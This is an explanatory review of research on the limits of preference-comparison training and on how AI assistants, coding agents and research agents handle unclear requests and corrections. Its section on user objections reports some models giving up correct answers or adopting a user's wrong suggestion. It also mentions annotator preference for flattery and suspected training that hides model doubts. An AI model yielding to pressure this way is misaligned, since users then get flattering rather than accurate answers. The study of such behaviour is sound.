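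Now suppose that doing some of both works poorly, and every user gives it only 1 point. Every user still ranks the three approaches in the same order, so the comparisons are identical, but cutting is now the best policy. No analysis of the comparisons can distinguish these two situations, because the comparisons record only the order of the approaches, and the right decision depends on how much users prefer one approach to another.

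Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a general version of this. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned in its first stage of training, and later training as learning which strategy to use for each request. The model can't recognise every request well enough to always pick the ideal strategy. This is like an election in which the requests are voters and the strategies are candidates. Doing some of both is a compromise candidate that few voters rank first.

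Their theorem covers any such model and any method of training it on comparisons alone. For at least one goal, the trained model will fall short of the best it could have been by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even when the comparisons are error-free, unlimited and collected during training. But this worst-case result shows only that such a goal exists, and doesn't show how often developers' actual goals resemble it.

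Models that reason at length often backtrack to recheck their work. This doesn't help on most problems, but it is valuable over the whole set. For each of 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, Zhao and colleagues picked two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. People might judge differently, though an annotator who looks at one correct answer at a time has little reason to reward the extra caution.

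Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion with a shorter proof. In their example, each of two models gives the better answer on one of two prompts. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that trains on comparisons alone must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

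### Why inconsistent choices can reveal more than consistent ones

People sometimes choose the worse of two answers, and a learner can use these mistakes to infer how much better the other answer is, provided they become rarer in a known way as the gap grows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. If they choose it with probability p, the gap is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The learner couldn't infer the gap from someone who never made mistakes, because they would choose the better answer 100% of the time whether the gap was 0.1 or 10.

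In the example of the 100 users, this would distinguish the two situations. If every user chose with Bradley–Terry noise, cutting would win about 44% of its comparisons against a good compromise and 71% against a weak one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each type of data can determine about a person's rewards. Noisy comparisons of this kind reveal more than error-free ones, which give only an order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains why an order is not enough when actions have uncertain results. Someone may rank an excellent report above an adequate one, and an adequate one above a ruined one, but that ranking doesn't show whether they would keep an adequate report or risk an edit that is equally likely to make it excellent or ruin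 it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses the same mathematics to show that comparisons with this noise completely determine the best policy, provided that people can see everything relevant about what they are comparing. Comparisons can therefore, in principle, give a model enough information to learn what to do.

However, the result needs unlimited data and exactly the right noise in people's choices. Skalse and colleagues say it relies "very heavily" on both, since the learner needs the exact rate at which people would choose each option, and many other patterns of error don't reveal the size of the gap. In practice, Whitfill and Slocum note, most datasets compare any two answers only once, which doesn't show how often people would make the same choice again. The reward model has to infer that from choices between other answers.

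Even when the percentages are known, they may not measure importance. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers differ by an obvious spelling error, and in the other, one answer contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer both times, so a Bradley–Terry fit would estimate the two improvements as equally large. According to Zhao and colleagues, the learner also has to know the form of the noise in advance. If the chance of choosing an answer depended on the ratio of the two scores, 1 against 2 and 10 against 20 would produce the same choices. Zhao and colleagues prove that comparisons with this kind of noise can still lead to a badly suboptimal model.

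### When annotators miss the difference

When annotators split evenly between two answers, the answers might be equally good, or one might be much better in a way the annotators didn't notice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". For example, if an assistant makes a board report plainer but accidentally changes a sales figure, comparing its version with an accurate one would be hard because hidden, since few annotators would check the figure against the original.

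Xing adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry model. One multiplies the true gap by the attention the annotator gives it, and the other is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = default + attention × true gap

If inattention shrinks a true score gap of 10 to 0.2, annotators choose the better answer 55% of the time. They would do the same if they paid full attention to a true gap of 0.2, so a learner can't tell the two cases apart from the labels. When annotators pay no attention and have no default tendency, the labels split 50–50 and carry no information about the answers. More labels of the same kind don't help, because any set of scores can reproduce the observed choices with a suitable combination of attention and defaults.

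Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is the worst. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, but B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easier to see. The majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted model scores B above A, because B's large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

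No set of scores reproduces all three percentages. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting then finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, giving more weight to the pairs people compared more often. They tested this on artificial data with known choice probabilities. When the Bradley–Terry model was correct, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in those probabilities from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8. When the model was wrong, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6, and no amount of data would remove all of it.

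Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation was cyclic, meaning that no single ranking score could represent it. Chance alone would have produced about 2.5%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, so a single score summarises these votes fairly well. Cycles could also arise because different people asked different questions, so they don't establish that anybody overlooked anything.

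Developers could record more than which answer an annotator chose. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann (2025) uses response times and agreement between annotators as noisy clues to how strong a preference is. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to follow annotators' reading and found that they were more likely to re-read the answer they went on to choose. Labels alone don't show whether annotators disagree because their opinions differ, because they are unsure or because some of them worked carelessly. Records of how they reached their choices may help developers distinguish these causes.

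### Asking how much better

A more direct way to learn how strongly people prefer one answer to another is to ask them. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much annotators would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Developers had avoided numerical feedback because they feared it would be noisy, hard to compare between people and tiring to give. The annotators reported that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer.

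Training on the amounts annotators would pay improved results where it should have. When annotators chose between two simple models that differed on three prompts, this training favoured the model they preferred 90% of the time, against 83% for training on choices alone. With a full-sized chatbot, both methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (52% and 51%). Weighting each pair by what annotators would pay raised the figures to 57% and 53%. On style, the model trained on choices alone did better, at 67% to 56%.

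The weighted result is less impressive than it looks, because the model was trained and evaluated on the same kind of judgment. The amounts were also hypothetical, and people often spend imaginary money more freely than their own. Still, the amounts came from real annotators, and collecting them adds very little work.

Zhao and colleagues find that relatively few numerical judgments are needed. The number required to keep the shortfall within a fixed factor grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Flagging especially poor answers could be enough. A thumbs-down can mark an answer as bad in itself, which a choice between two answers never does.

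None of this alone would have fixed the board report. A user who would pay ten dollars for a better version has shown how much they care, but not that the jargon was the problem.

### What a rater can't do

In a conversation, a user can point to the word that caused the trouble. A comparison covers every difference between two drafts at once, so it doesn't show which difference mattered to the rater. Developers can avoid this problem by showing drafts that differ in only one respect, but they have to guess which respect to vary before the rater has told them anything.

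Richer forms of feedback can identify part of the problem. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions in ten simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and driving. A description here assigns a value to a set of features, roughly as a user does by objecting to jargon. Agents trained on descriptions or on preferences between them generally performed best. But a program generated all the feedback from the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that people could give descriptions this accurate.

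Raters also can't reject the question. Unlike the passers-by at Stanford who asked which flower the student meant, a rater who is unsure what a prompt means still has to choose. People often declare a tie when they can, as they did in 31% of the Chatbot Arena contests in Xing's data. A tie button is useful, but raters can't use it to say that both drafts answered the wrong request.

Some raters may have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) checks for this by grouping prompts by the kind of harm they involve and comparing how much each annotator's ratings vary within a group with how much they vary within random sets of that annotator's ratings. Someone with a stable view of one kind of harm should rate those prompts more consistently than a random set. If they don't, they may have no real opinion, they may be forming one on the spot, or the measurement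 may be at fault. A follow-up question could help tell these explanations apart, but the rating form has no place for one.

The largest loss may be that raters get no reply after they click, so they have no chance to make a third-position repair. A rater who chose the short plain draft for its vocabulary never finds out that the reward model now also gives short drafts higher scores. Developers who collect comparisons in several rounds do show raters what the updated model writes, but these are often different raters, and nothing connects a new draft to the choice that shaped it.

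Many annotators also never took part in the conversation, so they are at the same disadvantage as the overhearers in the tangram task. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* gives the usual explanation, that speakers design what they say for the common ground they have with their partner. If the board-report user had spent an hour discussing the board with a colleague before typing the request, the colleague would know what "easier" meant, but an annotator would have to guess.

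Telling outside annotators to imagine being the user can't easily make up for their having no memory of what the user meant. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) had users rate conversations they had just taken part in, then asked outside annotators to judge the same conversations "as if they were the users". It collected both because nobody knew whether outsiders' judgments accurately reflect users' preferences.

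The assistant may be in a similar position to the annotator. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) describes dialogue systems as "structurally overhearers" when developers train and test them on fixed transcripts, because the systems can't help establish what people meant. When an annotator judges such a system's responses, both are overhearers, and the person who wrote the request takes no part. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user has an advantage over a stranger's more careful comparison because it comes from the person who made the request.

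### Why comparisons are still worth collecting

Pukdee and colleagues note that people often find it far easier to express a preference than to score consistently. One person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9, and the same person's scores may drift during an afternoon. Asking people to choose between two drafts avoids both problems.

Comparisons are also less ambiguous than free language in that the learner knows exactly which two outputs the person saw and which one they chose. After hearing "I meant the jargon", the learner still has to decide which words count as jargon, whether to define or replace them, and what to do about terms the board uses every day. In the board-report calculation, a spoken correction beats a well-chosen comparison only if the assistant understands it more than 88% of the time. Current language models probably understand a remark this clear that often, but Jeon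 and colleagues were writing in 2020, when turning instructions into robot behaviour was harder.

Choices are also easier to pool, because developers can add up thousands of them without first working out whether the people who made them use words in the same way. Pooling averages out individual annotators' errors, but it doesn't remove a shared preference for flattery or catch a mistake in a response that most annotators miss.

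Comparisons are cheap to collect, but the returns from collecting more to make up for their weakness diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the improvement from training grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided that the developer lets the model move far enough from its starting point. By that formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the improvement by only about 41%. They tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of people, and it fitted the results closely.

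Exact scores for the same answers would have the same limit as choices between two of them, because the best of a million random drafts is not much better than the best of a thousand. The proof of the limit uses only the fact that the labels concern answers someone has already generated. A person who describes a draft that nobody has written yet isn't limited in the same way.

The best kind of feedback may also change as the learner improves. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose whichever kind would teach it the most, demonstrations were best at first, when it knew little about what the person wanted, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. The tangram pairs made a similar shift, from long descriptions to short names.

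## How well do AI assistants notice and repair misunderstandings now?

When a request is unclear, the assistant can ask about it before acting, or the user can correct the result. In chats with AI, users have done most of this work. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) drew on 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compared them with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant and another asks for help with tasks such as booking a hotel. The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled what each turn did to establish understanding, such as asking a clarifying question, correcting the other party or rephrasing a request.

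Users of the AI assistants corrected or reworded something in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% when the assistant was human. Shaikh and colleagues report 18% for corrections and 5% for rewordings, but they may have swapped the two figures, because they also describe a rate of 10.7% as higher than the rate of correction. The 10.7% is the share of WildChat sessions in which a returning user started afresh with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous half-hour. These users may leave no correction in the old conversation, so counts within conversations miss some misunderstandings.

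Shaikh and colleagues report that AI assistants clarified a third as often as people did, a figure that compares the assistants (2% of turns) with their users (6%). The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns, so the AI assistants asked about as often as people in the same role. The AI assistants probably needed to ask more, because their users had to correct them far more often than users corrected the human assistants. Part of that difference may come from the tasks, since a hotel booking in MultiWOZ is easier to specify than the essays and code that people request in WildChat.

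The gap is clearer for follow-up questions, which build on something both sides have understood. Users asked 15.6 times as many of these as the AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did.

AI assistants often wrote more instead of asking for clarification. In 45% of their turns, they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for the human assistants. A long answer can cover several readings of a vague request. For example, an assistant asked to make a report easier for the board might return a shorter version, a plainer version and some advice on layout. The user avoids answering a question but has to find the relevant part, and the answer doesn't help if every reading is wrong.

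Corrections also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance that a user would correct or reword something was 12% at the first opportunity and 30% if they had just done so. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. One misunderstanding may well lead to the next, for example when an assistant keeps building on a wrong reading, but the pattern could also arise just because some conversations are harder than others. If one conversation in seven had a 48% chance of a correction at every turn and the rest had a 6% chance, the figures would be 12% and 30% even if no correction affected another.

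Three of the researchers labelled 108 messages by hand to check GPT-4o-mini's labels. The two sets of labels matched fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect. But only seven of those messages contained a clarification, so a rate as low as 2% could be off by a good deal.

### Trouble in half of conversations

Trouble is still common in more recent logs. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, from between April 25 and May 9, 2026, and found friction in 49.7% of them. They define friction as anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal, so it includes false statements and files the assistant couldn't open as well as misunderstandings.

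In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the user gave a vague request and the assistant misread it. In another 18.8%, the friction came from the vague request alone. Together, these two groups make up about 30% of all the conversations in the study. Limits on what the assistant could do accounted for 28.5% of the friction, and made-up information for only 8.3%.

Requests were usually vague, with a most common score of 2 on a scale where 1 stands for "vague, high-level goals with minimal detail". The principle of least collaborative effort would predict this, since people count on the listener to help. When more was at stake, people were more precise and their conversations were longer, averaging 12.4 turns for the highest-stakes tasks and 6.5 for the lowest.

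Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. They made what Shao and colleagues call a repair in, by coincidence, also 49.7%, and reworded the request in 22.3%. These repairs are broader than third-position repairs because they include pasting in a text that the assistant had failed to open. Other users left the assistant to work out the problem from a terse command or a vague complaint, which gives it little more information than a thumbs-down.

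The trouble turned out to be productive in 61.8% of cases where users made a repair and 67.1% where they asked a question or otherwise tried to pin down the problem. It was productive more often when they challenged the assistant's reasoning (81.5%), asked for a simpler output (80.3%) or corrected a factual error (76.8%). Rewording the request was less successful. The result was unproductive in 19.8% of cases where users only changed the language and 40.4% where they reworded after removing an image.

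This fits the research on human conversation, because a repair identifies what went wrong, which a reworded request often doesn't. But people who can identify an error may know more about the subject, or have a problem that is easier to fix. The scoring also favours questions, since Shao and colleagues count trouble as productive if it leads to clarification, whether or not the user gets a better result.

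All these figures come from a model's labels, and the evidence that the labels are accurate is thin. For each type of label, Shao and colleagues compared a Claude model's choices with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The two agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until the model matched their labels on all ten, so the final agreement doesn't show how well the labels would match on new conversations. To protect privacy, Anthropic gave the researchers only totals for clusters of similar conversations, so they couldn't check individual labels or trace what happened after a particular correction. The 49.7% figure is best taken to mean that about half of these chats had some trouble, broadly defined. It doesn't show that assistants have got worse since the earlier logs, because Shaikh and colleagues counted turns in those logs, not whole conversations.

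### Requests that an assistant should query

Logs show how users reacted, but not whether the assistant should have asked a question first. To test this, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a model to predict, from the request alone, how the user would continue, and kept the requests it predicted correctly with the most confidence. If the user went on to correct the original assistant or probe for a misunderstanding, the assistant being tested scores a point for asking a clarifying question. If the user built on the answer, it scores for asking a follow-up question, and if the user did none of these, it scores for simply answering. The requests that call for clarification include "I need to remove a heart" and "What causes tailbone pain?"

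The seven models in the test averaged 23%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 27%. They did the right thing on 96% of the requests that needed no question, but on only 2% of the requests that needed one. These models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show how often current assistants ask.

The scoring also rewards asking often more than asking well. Only 139 of the 578 requests in the test set need no question, so an assistant that never asked anything would score 24%, about what the models got. An assistant that answered every request with "What do you mean?" would score 50%. Shaikh and colleagues raised a small Llama model to 54%, only slightly better than that, by using their prediction model to determine when it should ask. The response scored as right also depends on how one user reacted to an older model. Someone who asks about tailbone pain might be satisfied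 with a good list of causes and advice on when to see a doctor.

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) avoided this problem by using questions that have no answer. They gave five models 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones, such as one about rows that each hold minus six crayons. The models answered 85% to 98% of the solvable problems correctly, but declined to give a number for only 18% to 45% of the unsolvable ones.

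When the models gave a number for an unsolvable problem, they often also mentioned that something was wrong. About 70% of such replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 42% for Phi-4, a Microsoft model. These figures are rough because they come from a simple classifier that was right 75% of the time. Part of the failure is therefore in what a model does after noticing that something is wrong. The instructions may have contributed by telling the models to put a final answer in a box, which suggests that there is one.

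Assistants that listen to speech have a similar weakness. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took recordings from two sets of spoken questions and replaced the words that contained the answer with silence or noise. Human listeners confirmed that the altered versions were unanswerable. A model earned full credit for asking about the missing part, half for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and none for guessing. On the set of conversational questions, Gemini 2.5 answered 99.5% of the intact recordings correctly and scored 63 out of 100 on the altered ones. GPT-4o got 91.5% and 25, and Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, got 77% and 1.

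Gemini's repair score fell to 11 on the other set, which has longer recordings, while GPT-4o's rose to 36. So how well a model handles missing words in one setting is a poor guide to how well it handles them in another. A high repair score can also mislead. An older open model, Qwen2-Audio, scored 38 on the conversational questions, more than GPT-4o, but it answered only 5.5% of the intact ones correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore combine the two scores so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other.

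### What happens when the user objects

If the assistant doesn't ask, its response to an objection matters a lot. Lachenmaier and colleagues continued each of their maths conversations in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure about the particular answer it had given, or suggested that the answer should be 36. These correspond to the open request, restricted request and restricted offer that people use with each other. The researchers had picked a number that was wrong for every problem.

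| Model | Declined to give a number for an unsolvable problem | Kept a correct answer after an objection | Corrected a wrong answer after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 98% | 12–24% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 18% | 57–69% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 63–92% | up to 62% |

The last two columns cover solvable problems, and the ranges show how the results varied with the type of objection. GPT-4o was hard to mislead but also hard to correct. DeepSeek's model fixed most of its errors but also abandoned many correct answers. Claude kept nearly all its correct answers and fixed somewhat more errors than GPT-4o. It made only about 50 errors on these problems, though, so its range in the last column is imprecise.

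Claude's behaviour was less steady on the unsolvable problems. When it had wrongly given a number, it withdrew the number in 34% to 46% of cases after the two versions of "Are you sure?". When the user suggested 36, it withdrew the number in only 13% of cases and gave a new wrong answer in 39%. A specific suggestion saves effort between people, but it is less useful with a model that tends to accept suggestions whether or not they are right.

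However, "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information, unlike a correction such as "I meant the jargon", so this experiment measures how steady a model is more than how well it uses a correction. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which GPT models often failed to use corrections that supplied the missing information, but they did not test whether newer models do the same.

AI assistants can do worse in longer conversations even when the user doesn't object to anything. In 2025, Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a language model play the user, giving the pieces to the models being tested over several turns. According to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), all the tested models did about 30% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. Laban and colleagues attributed the drop mainly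 to unreliable performance over several turns.

*Intent Mismatch* attributes the loss in performance more to a mismatch between what users express and how models interpret it. The simulated users didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions, so the conversations had no third-position repair. Performance recovered substantially when an extra step rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clearer. Most users on Claude.ai took active steps when they ran into trouble, so the 30% loss is a poor estimate of what real users lose. It may be a better measure of how much assistants rely on users to take those steps.

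*Found in Conversation* (2026) reran the test with five models and found the failure "largely closeable" through training that used only a model's own answers to full instructions as target answers. The five include Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than leading assistants. The test has only about 100 instructions per task, and simulating each conversation ten times evens out the randomness in a model's replies but doesn't add variety to the instructions.

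### When coding agents stop to ask

An agent can work through many steps before it replies, so a misunderstanding can do more harm than one bad answer, but the agent also has more chances to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

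The table gives the most common reasons for stopping and for interrupting, as Claude classified them.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
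| To find out what a vague request meant | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were about vague requests. In the largest group, Claude Code set out possible approaches and let the user choose. These stops work much like the hovering block in the Lego experiment, because the user can redirect the work early. Almost a third of users' interruptions served the same purpose, supplying context or corrections before the work was finished.

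Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction in any case.

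These figures show that a widely used agent does ask questions, which the earlier chat logs might not lead one to expect, but they don't show that it asks them well. Anthropic warns that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments" and may ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops. The data also can't show how often Claude Code should have asked and didn't, because users interrupt only when they notice a problem. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Either better understanding of requests or better programming could explain both changes.

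### When research agents answer a different question

Coding agents can run their code to find some of their mistakes. An agent that writes a research report has no such check on whether it has answered the question the user had in mind. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) first examined what real users leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used a research agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions until they were satisfied with the answers. Wen and colleagues compared the first and final versions of 203 questions and found that 176 of the final versions contained something new. Of those 176, 45% added a limit such as a time or place, 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added a preference about the answer.

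They then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. Another model scored every answer on how well it met the needs stated in the complete question. The table shows the results on one benchmark, ResearchQA, when all three kinds of detail were missing.

| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, vague question | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
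|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On the other two benchmarks, scores fell by between 26% and 53%. Wen and colleagues could check the citations of two of the agents, and the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. A report can therefore be just as well sourced when it answers a question the user didn't ask, and good citations make such a report more convincing. This supports Traum's doubts about treating a relevant reply as evidence of understanding.

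Agents asked for clarification least often when the question still looked complete. GPT-5.4 asked in 18% of cases when the ResearchQA questions had lost all their detail, but in less than 2% when they had lost only their limits. One question was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Like the engineer who pointed out shelters instead of roads, the agent had no reason to ask, because the shorter question still made sense.

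No agent could have guessed that the user had tonsillectomies in mind, so part of the loss reflects missing information rather than the agent's judgment. Vaguer wording also didn't always lower the score. When Wen and colleagues replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent" in another question, DR Tulu still covered both substances, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

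The experiment may also understate how often agents would ask clarifying questions if developers designed them to. The instructions didn't mention that a question might be incomplete, and the public version of DR Tulu couldn't take a follow-up message, so asking for clarification would have been of little use. Wen and colleagues also left out commercial research products that don't reveal their search steps, and these may handle vague questions differently.

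In three of the four conditions, agents that stated an assumption and carried on lost more quality than agents that showed no sign of noticing a problem. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed the omission mainly when it left them very unsure what the user meant, so their guesses were more likely to be wrong. A stated assumption still tells the user how the agent read the question, which helps them see why the report missed the point. But the agent has already done the research by then, and the user has to read enough of the report to spot the mistake and then start again.

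## Does training on ratings and comparisons teach models not to ask?

Many assistants answer vague requests when they should first ask what the user means, and preference training is an obvious possible cause. An annotator who compares a full answer with a clarifying question may well choose the answer, and a model trained on thousands of such choices could stop asking. To test this, researchers need to compare the same model before and after preference training, because two different assistants differ in too many other ways.

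### One model at several stages of training

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), which came before Shaikh's study of the WildChat and Bing logs, compared a language model's messages with those people had written at the same points in conversations. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gave another emotional support, taught them English or tried to persuade them to donate to charity. At each of the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turns, they gave the model the conversation so far and told it to play that role. GPT-4 then labelled whether the model's message and the person's asked a clarifying question, asked a follow-up question or only acknowledged what the other person had said.

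GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, used these acts 77.5% less often than people did. The English teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6%. In the other two collections, GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification, though people rarely did either (3.1% and 0.3%).

To find out which stage of training was responsible, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example answers and then on comparisons. They saved ten versions during each stage and measured how well each version agreed with the human supporters about when to use each act. Training on example answers made no consistent difference. As training on comparisons went on, agreement fell for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

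Mistral's rate of asking for clarification, however, rose slightly, from 0.5% of messages to 0.9%, though both figures are too small to be precise. This was also a single training run on synthetic comparisons, so it doesn't directly test what models learn from human annotators.

The Archangel models are a better test because they learned from human feedback. Other researchers had trained these versions of Llama 7B with two common methods: DPO, which learns directly from comparisons, and PPO, which uses a reward model. The table shows how each version behaved in the emotional support conversations. Agreement is on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

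| Version | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments | Clarifying questions | Agreement on when to clarify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% | 14 |
| After example answers | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% | 14 |
| After example answers and DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 5 |
| After example answers and PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% | 7 |
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% | 48 |

Preference training cut follow-up questions by 20% to 26%. Clarifying questions became slightly rarer with DPO and slightly more common with PPO, but they had dropped more earlier, when the models were trained on example answers. Preference training also reduced the models' agreement with people about when to clarify. The human figure of 48 is based on only four clarifications, so it is a rough target.

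These are small models from 2023, and later work mostly tests finished models, so it can't separate the effects of different training stages. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 575 ambiguous questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but they nearly always gave an answer when asked for one. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so about 5% of the time at most.

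Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards models for hiding their doubts, but they didn't test this. Their prompt called for an answer, which may have discouraged questions. Many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so they were worse at recognising ambiguity than the 60% to 80% figure suggests. The results are consistent with the claim that preference training teaches models not to ask, but they don't replicate the earlier experiment. The newest model in the test was GPT-4.1.

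### What a question is worth before anyone replies

In the data that Mistral learned from, Shaikh and colleagues found a question in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. This hints that training on such data may teach models to ask less. But the figures cover all questions, including offers of further help, so they don't show whether clarifying questions were also less common in the preferred answers.

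Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest why annotators might prefer a guess at what the user meant over a clarifying question. Annotators usually see the conversation so far and some candidates for the next turn. At that point the guess looks like a complete answer, while the question hasn't led to one yet. Zhang and colleagues propose letting annotators answer the question and read the assistant's next reply before they judge. Each candidate's score is then the share of people who end up with the answer they wanted.

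They illustrate the method with a request that contains the word "football". As a simpler example, suppose three people ask, "How long is a football game?" Two mean association football, which lasts 90 minutes, and one means American football, which has 60 minutes of play. If they judge only the first reply, the two who mean association football have good reason to prefer "90 minutes" to a question. The scores change if everyone answers the question before judging, because it can then lead to the right answer for all three.

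| First reply | What happens next | People with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "90 minutes" | Nothing | 2 of 3 |
| "Association or American football?" | Each person gets the answer for their sport | 3 of 3 |
| "Men's or women's football?" | The assistant tells everyone 90 minutes | 2 of 3 |

The second reply wins. The third ties with the direct answer and loses, because Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of answering. If all three people had meant association football, the second reply would also have tied and lost.

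They tested these labels on three small models, using simulated users in place of annotators. For comparison, they trained other versions with an ordinary reward model, which had learned from 3.8 million judgments of single replies. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the final answers matched what the users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
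| Always asks, after example questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, after ordinary preference labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, after labels that reflect the next answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

In a second experiment, the models could choose whether to ask. Training on the new labels raised the share of requests they asked about from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. A model can therefore learn to ask from comparisons, since the new labels were still pairwise comparisons and the training method was DPO, which Shaikh and colleagues had used on Mistral.

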